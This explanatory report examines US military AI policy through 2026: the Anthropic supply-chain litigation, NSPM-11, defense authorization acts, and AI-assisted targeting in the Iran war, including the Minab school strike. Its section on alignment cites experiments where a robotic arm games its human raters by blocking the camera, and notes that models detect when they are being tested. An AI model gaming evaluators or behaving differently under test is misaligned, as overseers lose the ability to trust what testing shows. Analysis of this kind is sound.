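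The two courts disagree on free speech, partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin judged three measures together, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors. Anthropic's refusal to sign a defense contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the refusal explains much better.

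But Lin also found that the formal Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same failed negotiation, and relied on the same memorandum for both, so it is hard to see how Anthropic's public statements could have motivated only one of them. The judges disagreed about Hegseth's motives after reading the same evidence.

They also disagreed about urgency. Lin found no emergency that excused the government from warning Anthropic first, while the D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to act before hearing from the company. Lin's view is more convincing, since the department had used Claude under these limits for a year and then gave itself another 180 days to remove it. She also relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, which the department had labeled a "Chinese military company". In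 that case, the court required notice and a chance to respond before such a label, unless the government showed a particular need for speed.

The two rulings can still both be in effect. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military business with companies that also serve the military, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's own systems and its contractors' work on those systems.

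### The rehearing petition, and whether Claude is still in use

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that an American company now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

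Before the panel ruled, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The fifteen included one from employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google and another from retired senior military officers. The briefs suggest that concern about the government's power over contractors extends well beyond Anthropic, though their number doesn't show which side is right.

No decision on the petition is publicly known as of early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. If the court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government also appealed Lin's temporary March order,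 and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

It is unclear whether anyone in the department still uses Claude. The 180-day deadline for removing it passed in early September, but the department has not announced that the removal is complete. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government's lawyers told Judge Lin during the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

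At least one part of the department apparently kept working with Anthropic after the designation. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Contractors are less able to wait. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely would go further than the surviving designation requires, but a company may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that no defense work depends on it.

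### What the courts did not decide about the clause

Neither court ruled on whether the department may require "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic did not dispute that the department can choose its vendors, so Hegseth's instruction to put the clause in every AI contract was not at risk in these cases. The courts also did not decide whether either use of Claude that Anthropic prohibited would be legal, or who decides what counts as lawful. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether it can force a company to supply a model without the usual limits.

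Signing the clause may not protect a company either. If its model refuses a lawful task because of ordinary safety training, the department could treat the refusal as a flaw to fix or as a breach of contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, the department could perhaps also treat it as a supply chain risk. The limits that OpenAI negotiated are similarly uncertain. The department agreed to them, but a later Secretary could decide that they endanger operations.

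The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore gives the clause more force than Hegseth's memorandum did. In January, a company that refused the clause could expect to lose the department's business. While the ruling stands, a company that refuses also risks having the department exclude its products from other contractors' defense work.

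## What have the White House and Congress added since?

On 5 June 2026, while Anthropic's two cases were still before the courts, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gives presidential backing to parts of Hegseth's strategy. Congress has mostly worked through the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law about three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, and Congress had not finished the 2027 act as of early December.

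### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

NSPM-11 applies to the department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That is a fair description of the emphasis, but the text itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains more about safety than Hegseth's memorandum does. Trump organized it around four "pillars":

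- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where commercial products don't suit the mission or its security needs.
- Assurance: agencies test their AI systems and make sure that they are reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and lawful.
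- Accountability: agencies don't use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The public text sets no 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that it mandates deployment "in just a month", but that target is Hegseth's. Trump instead gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement procedures so that they can bring in the best models quickly. He also ordered a classified annex, which might contain a stricter rule.

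The assurance pillar also makes the department's main complaint about Anthropic a matter of presidential policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump did not name Anthropic or require "any lawful use" clauses. A vendor could perhaps keep a usage policy, as long as it had no technical means of enforcing it.

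OpenAI's agreement is harder to reconcile with this rule because the company runs classifiers that could presumably block a request. The rule allows them if "knowledge and approval" excuses every kind of interference, since the department agreed to the arrangement, but they may violate it if the phrase applies only to modifications.

Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Ending a contract is milder than designating a company a supply chain risk, and Judge Lin later said the department could lawfully have taken that milder step against Anthropic.

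EPIC, a privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump paid "lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism is largely right about surveillance. The accountability pillar forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so it would not stop an office from analyzing purchased location records if the department's lawyers considered that legal and its leaders authorized it. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

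### Who is responsible for assurance?

Kane and Chaudhry also object that NSPM-11 directs no money to assurance, and they mistakenly say that it identifies no office responsible for it. Trump gave Hegseth, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same date, Hegseth, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. A committee on national security systems and the White House budget director had until 3 September to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems.

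It is unclear whether the officials met these deadlines, and some of the results may be classified.

The criticism is stronger if it means that no single office is responsible for the result. Three senior officials have to agree on the assurance strategy, and the memorandum mentions neither the CDAO nor the department's operational testing office. The NSA is a sensible choice for checking whether an attacker can tamper with a model, but it has less experience testing whether a targeting tool works for an artillery crew.

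Kane and Chaudhry are right about money. Trump asked for an AI test range and for research on reliability and control, but he named no sum and made both depend on the funds Congress provides. He could have told his budget director to request a specific amount, or told agencies to reserve part of their existing AI budgets for tests. The adoption tasks have no dedicated money either, but vendors have an obvious interest in seeing them done.

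### What Congress had already required

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act on 18 December 2025, after the House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, goes through its AI provisions. These bear most directly on the strategy:

- Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing all the department's major AI systems, including their testing, security and compliance with ethical principles.
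- Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including a view of the department's legal analysis.
- Sections 1512 and 1513 require a cybersecurity policy for AI and security standards that the department must write into relevant contracts.
- Section 218 creates an alternative, more agile testing route for new software programs.
- Section 1534 sets up a task force on computing environments for AI.
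- Section 902 gives the chief technology officer, Emil Michael, a duty to support the rapid transition of new technology into operational use.
- Section 1532 bans the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department, along with those of companies linked to its funder.

Congress therefore endorsed some of Hegseth's aims before he announced them, and attached safeguards that his Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. But the department writes the assessment framework, and Kraus suspects the framework will be less focused on safety than the statute suggests, because Hegseth tolerates more risk. Congress could check this by asking which systems have failed an assessment and what happened to them afterwards.

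Section 1535 of the act creates a committee of senior officials to forecast advanced AI and plan for its risks, including those of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human intellectual work). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, noted that the committee received no dedicated staff or budget, and warned that busy leaders might delegate the work to subordinates with less power.

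### The unfinished bill for 2027

The fiscal 2027 bill has had a much harder time in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June (The Washington Times, 2026), but Senate Democrats blocked it in July. The House passed its own bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran, not to the AI provisions.

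None of the 2027 provisions on military AI is law yet, and negotiators may have dropped or rewritten some of them. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final package could appear within days. The package was expected to include limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

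The Senate committee's text would put much of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department would have to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Congress would add requirements that are easier to check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

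The text would write the directive's senior review into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could be especially useful for AI-assisted targeting, where one unit may see a fault only once and not know that other units have seen it too. The text would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee wants the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so none of this is meant to oppose the department's plans. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

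One weakness is that the committee relies on the operational testing office to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. That office has already lost more than half its staff, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office will have few people to carry out its new legal duty.

A provision from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to AI that recommends targets, matches weapons to them or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then probably cover planning software such as Agent Network. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the provision a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general,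 supported legislative oversight but expected Congress to have trouble loosening the restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

The Senate committee's text is less specific about surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. Senator Gillibrand's separate bill would bar the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Unlike the committee's text, her bill would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. None of these committee provisions settles whether the department may insist that vendors permit "any lawful use".

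### The money

The available totals cover defense as a whole. An authorization act sets policy and approves spending levels, but the department can spend only what Congress then provides in an appropriations act.

| Date | Measure | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fiscal 2026 authorization | $900.6 billion | Law |
| 2026 | Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $1.5 trillion | Request |
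| June 2026 | Senate committee's fiscal 2027 authorization | $1.14 trillion | Not passed by the Senate |
| July 2026 | House fiscal 2027 authorization | $1.15 trillion | Passed by the House only |
| November 2026 | Senate committee's fiscal 2027 appropriations | $1.07 trillion | Pending |

Perez reported that the request includes $350 billion that the administration hopes to get through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The Senate committee's $1.14 trillion (Breaking Defense, 2026) does not include that money.

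The last row comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request for priorities such as munitions, shipbuilding and drones. Its draft bill is dated 15 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began.

None of these totals shows how much would go to the strategy. Hegseth gave no cost for it and Trump gave none for NSPM-11, so outsiders cannot compare spending on adoption with spending on testing. Congress could require the department to report the two amounts separately.

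### What a later secretary could undo

A new secretary could cancel much of the strategy in an afternoon. The table lists what supports its main parts now.

| Part of the strategy | Support | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day target for new models | Hegseth's memorandum | A secretary, though NSPM-11 would still call for speed |
| Barrier Removal Board | Hegseth's memorandum | A secretary |
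| Pace-setting projects and monthly rankings | Hegseth's memorandum | A secretary |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Hegseth's memorandum and signed contracts | A secretary for new contracts, and both parties for existing ones |
| Models without ideological bias | Trump's 2025 order and NSPM-11 | A president |
| Use of special hiring and pay authorities | NSPM-11 | A president |
| Faster testing route for software | Section 218 | Congress |
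| Chief technology officer's duty to speed up fielding | Section 902 | Congress |

The most contested parts have the weakest legal support. A secretary could abolish the Barrier Removal Board, but would need the president to change NSPM-11 before letting vendors switch off their models. A president could also rescind NSPM-11, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum.

In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group ARI complained that Directive 3000.09 is easy to remove. Some of the safeguards are just as easy to remove, but the assessment framework in Section 1533 is more secure because it would also bind Hegseth's successors.

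Cancelling an order would not reverse everything done under it. GenAI.mil, for example, would probably keep its users even if it were no longer a pace-setting project.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command is meant to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and help the force adapt them quickly in war.

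Project Agincourt is the team setting up the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project and reports directly to Hegseth. In a one-page memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, West and deputy Max Strasiser aimed for initial operations by 1 October 2027. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January.

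Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command requires authorization by statute. The need for a statute is clearest for the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants. A combatant command normally fights with forces that the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip under powers Congress gave them. The new command would need similar powers to buy its own drones and shape the careers of their operators. But existing law lets a president establish a combatant command, so Trump might be able to create a more limited headquarters without a new act. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

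Congress may establish the command by statute anyway. More than three months before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robotics and autonomous systems command in its 2027 bill and made it responsible for joint training and doctrine. If the final act keeps that provision, the department will have to adapt its plans to it.

No publicly known document links Autonomous Warfare Command to the January strategy. Both cover drones, but the department has not announced whether the CDAO would keep Swarm Forge or hand it to the new command.

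## What does the use of AI in the Iran war show about the strategy?

The use of AI in the Iran war is weak evidence about the strategy, because most of the AI known to have played a part was in place before January 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, fifty days after Hegseth signed the strategy. US commanders used Maven, the department's AI targeting and intelligence system, to plan strikes at a pace that supporters could cite as proof that speed wins. Critics could dispute that by pointing to a US strike on the first day that hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

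### From data to an approved strike

Maven combines satellite images, radar data, human source reports and other feeds in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how officers plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software can suggest targets, help rank them and compare ways of attacking each one, including the fuel and munitions required. Senior officials said the military relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

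For a fixed site such as a headquarters, Albergotti's account and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence, often years in advance, and record the site in a database.
2. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, puts the site on its target list, and military lawyers scrutinize the list.
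3. Officers rank the targets and choose weapons, with suggestions from Maven.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel.
5. Staff may also carry out "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A commander decides whether to strike.

AI does more of the finding when a target is unknown or moving, such as a missile launcher on a truck.

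In Albergotti's account, Anthropic's Claude had the fairly narrow job of quickly scanning documents and summarizing the relevant ones. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role, writing that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" targets. The two descriptions may overlap, since a summary can influence how sites are ranked. No public record shows what Claude contributed to the selection of any single target. The military also used Grok within Maven for operations against Iran, according to a government court brief covered in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

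### Targets proposed and targets struck

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) presents that remark alongside some of the campaign's figures, which are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that Central Command generated and prioritized with Claude and Maven | Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post |
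| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | O'Connor |
| More than 3,000 in the first days | Targets hit | The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data |
| 5,000 in a single day | Claimed targeting capacity | Kane and Chaudhry, citing the book *Project Maven* |

The first two figures are nearly equal, but they don't show how many of the targets US forces struck were ones Maven had proposed. O'Connor describes the opening attack as a joint US-Israeli one but doesn't specify whether the count includes Israeli strikes. O'Connor describes the 13,000 as targets and dates the figure to the one-month mark, while Kane and Chaudhry count strikes. Several strikes can hit one target, so the number of separate places hit may be lower than 13,000.

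The 13,000 strikes over 38 days average about 340 a day, roughly a third of the number of targets on the first day. The 5,000 figure is a claim about how many targets the system can process, and no published account has US forces striking that many in a day.

The capacity figure gives a sense of how much checking such a system could require. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each target (an assumed number), 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working an eight-hour shift, and 5,000 would take about 104 people. The department can add computing power much faster than it can train reviewers. Shanahan, who led Project Maven and then the Joint AI Center, said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the jobs.

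### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) analyzes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off building. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

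According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. O'Connor gives the same totals for deaths and children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The most detailed explanations concern old data. Crust News, citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command got the coordinates from an outdated database, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the school still belonged to the compound. An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, identifies that database as MIDB, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on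 manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases flagged intelligence on possible targets in Iran as severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

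### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said in March that human error was to blame. They believed the compound was a fixed target that analysts had probably listed long before. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

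According to later reports on the unpublished Pentagon investigation, AI was partly to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports similar findings.

These accounts are compatible. If Maven displayed an analyst's old entry as a ranked target with coordinates and a suggested weapon, reviewers may have assumed the system had already checked it. That would be automation bias, even though a human made the original error. But the press reports do not explain what "overreliance" meant in this case, which could range from trusting a ranked list to skipping a review.

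Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. Palantir has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it without the system's logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). It is believable that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, as the company showed in its lawsuit over the supply chain designation. For the same reason, Anthropic cannot settle the question of Claude's role.

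### The missing findings

The department had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared, and no later release is publicly known. Investigators from outside Central Command gave it their findings in April. A US official told Cohen that the release was delayed because failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes had to be examined. Crust News, again citing Bloomberg, reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November.

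By early July, the department had also not ordered a third-stage damage assessment, which reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always conducts one after a notable strike. The US official said the separate investigation replaced it, while one of Cohen's other sources said both could have gone ahead at once.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the school strike. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that "there can be a conclusive report". That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Crust News.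 The State Department did not consider the UN report credible.

### Does the campaign's speed vindicate the strategy?

Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo of the first day was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI probably contributed, since Maven shortens the planning of each strike. But the military also had a target list it had built up over decades, and its weapons and communications had improved since 2003. No published analysis separates these causes.

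The strategy had little time to affect the military's use of AI in the war. The department began Maven in 2017, and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. On 28 February, the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and the deadline for the "any lawful use" clause were both more than four months away. Agent Network, the project closest to what Maven did in Iran, did not launch until June. Grok may be an exception, because Hegseth announced it for GenAI.mil in January, but public accounts do not establish when it was added to Maven or whether that was a result of the strategy. The speed of the campaign is better evidence for the value of the slower investments of the previous eight years, including some that the department made under its Responsible AI policy, than for the value of the strategy.

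The speed of the campaign also doesn't show that it succeeded. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted. But nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

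That is a strong reason not to measure success by the number of strikes, but it is weak evidence about how well the software worked. Maven can help a commander hit a missile depot, but it cannot determine whether destroying depots will reopen a strait. If the war's aims were unrealistic, the campaign would have disappointed with any targeting system.

### Does the school strike refute it?

Most of the reported failures at Minab were years old when Hegseth signed the memorandum. The fence dates from about 2016 and the analyst's note from 2019. The strategy did not create the gap between databases, which fits Hegseth's complaint about data trapped in separate systems. The memorandum ordered wider access to intelligence data by 8 February, twenty days before the strike. Even if officials met that deadline, they would still have needed people or software to match the old note to the target entry.

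Another decision by Hegseth's department is more directly connected to the deaths. In 2025 it ended a program for reducing civilian harm that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analyzing the risks in depth. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, these policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. A check for civilians might well have found the school, which had a website. But ending the program was a separate decision from the AI strategy, and it would have removed the same protection from a campaign planned without AI.

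The memorandum's emphasis on speed could still have affected the strike. Hegseth had told officials to weigh risks as if at war, and seven weeks later commanders bypassed warnings to save time. But his instruction was about obstacles to adopting AI, not about approving targets. No public evidence indicates that the commanders had it in mind, and the fact that it was the first day of a war could by itself explain why they rushed.

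Minab does expose a danger in the strategy's general approach. Suppose one database entry in 500 is badly wrong. At 50 targets a day, a commander would hit a wrong one about every ten days and could recheck the rest of the list after the first mistake. At 1,000 a day, the commander would hit about two on the first day, before anyone had time to correct the list, even if AI had not made any single entry worse. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor, warning that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up existing errors.

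AI could also help to protect civilians. Some targeting experts want software that automatically compares target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Hegseth's memorandum fits that pattern, since its measures for AI are speed, usage and mission impact. The department could count civilian harm as part of mission impact, but it has not published a definition that includes it.

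*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The department has not published any for Iran. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because deaths can also rise when the military attacks more targets or chooses targets in cities. A fair comparison would need civilian deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without Maven.

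### Records that could settle the cause

For Minab, a few specific records would show whether AI caused the error or was merely in use at the time:

- **The target's history.** It would show when the compound entered the list and whether Maven moved it up. If planners had already scheduled it for the first day, the software's ranking probably made no difference.
- **What reviewers saw on screen.** If Maven failed to display the age of the images or the warning about old intelligence, its design contributed to the strike. If it displayed both, responsibility lies mainly with the people who went ahead.
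- **The language models' prompts and answers.** These would establish whether anyone asked Claude or Grok about the site, and whether a summary left out a document that mentioned the school.
- **The review log.** It would record who checked the target, for how long, and whether anyone asked for vetting or a comparison of images.
- **An audit of other first-day targets.** If entries that Maven had ranked highly received less checking than others of the same age, that would support the charge of overreliance.

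Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the department may already have some of the answers. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers by July, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

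## Is moving too slowly a greater risk than fielding flawed AI?

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offered no evidence and made no exceptions. He is probably right about a tool that drafts letters. But he is often wrong about a tool that helps choose targets, at least in peacetime, because a serious mistake does far more harm and a few weeks' delay usually does little.

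### What "imperfect alignment" means

"Alignment" could mean two things here. AI researchers use it for how well a system pursues the goals people intend, while officials also use it for agreement among offices. If Hegseth meant the first, he was telling the department to field models that may not do what troops want. If he meant the second, he was telling it to stop waiting for every office to sign off, which is much less controversial.

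*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes "alignment" in the AI sense, while noting that Hegseth did not define it. The CDAO's glossary on AI.mil supports that reading, defining alignment in generative AI as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, reported that AI safety advocates, including some at Anthropic, also thought the sentence was about guardrails and worried that it glossed over them.

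Hegseth's own usage suggests the opposite. Elsewhere in the Department of War memorandum, he used related words only about policy, as when he ordered that existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. In the Starbase speech, which the Department of War published, he repeated the sentence almost word for word, right after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles" that take months or years.

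The Navy copied the sentence into its own AI strategy in July without clarifying what "alignment" means. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets it as alignment "in these systems", but that wording is the outlet's own. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) paraphrases the same Navy strategy as ranking possible uses of AI by "feasibility, impact and alignment", where "alignment" almost certainly means fit with the mission.

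No official explanation of the word is publicly known. A defense official told Albergotti that the department would deploy only models without "ideological constraints", but that is a different subject. In February, Under Secretary Michael told Defense One (2026) that the department's AI ethics principles still applied, so he evidently did not read the sentence as permission to ignore them. The AI sense seems somewhat more likely in a memorandum about AI models, though the drafter may have meant both. The ambiguity matters because an official could cite the sentence to skip either a coordination meeting or a safety test.

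In the same interview, Michael described an "extremely dangerous" case in which an AI agent suddenly stops working because of its maker's built-in safeguards. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said. An agent that abandons a commander's lawful task is not doing what its user intends, so it is misaligned in the CNAS sense. The department apparently accepts imperfect alignment in general, but not when a vendor's safeguards cause it.

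### Misaligned and unreliable models

A misaligned model is different from one that makes a lot of mistakes. CNAS describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated how well it grasped objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end.

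Both systems did well in training, and making them more capable would not have helped. Similarly, CNAS says that if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may just find more of them. So Hegseth's assurance that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day" is a good reason to expect fewer ordinary errors, but a weaker reason to expect fewer failures of this kind.

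Tests can also miss misalignment because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. These are 2025 models. CNAS acknowledges that the worst behavior had appeared in contrived experiments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models that misbehaved less often than earlier ones.

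### The argument for speed

Fortune (2026) quotes Michael's short version of the argument: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The longer version, which officials have spread over speeches, testimony and strategies, has four premises:

1. Military AI is a race.
2. Learning compounds, so the force that learns faster gets further and further ahead.
3. Rivals will not wait for the United States to finish its tests.
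4. Technology that nobody uses protects nobody.

Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, correctly objects that Hegseth assumed the first premise instead of arguing for it. The risk of delay depends on the kind of race. Coming second in a race to build the first atomic bomb could have been disastrous. Hegseth describes a race that will last "for the foreseeable future" and that the United States already leads, so a one-month delay is much less likely to make it lose.

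The Navy's strategy states the second premise most clearly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes its prediction that, in a long conflict, "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". The Hudson Institute similarly argues that the side that fields innovations faster can impose "compounding costs" on the other.

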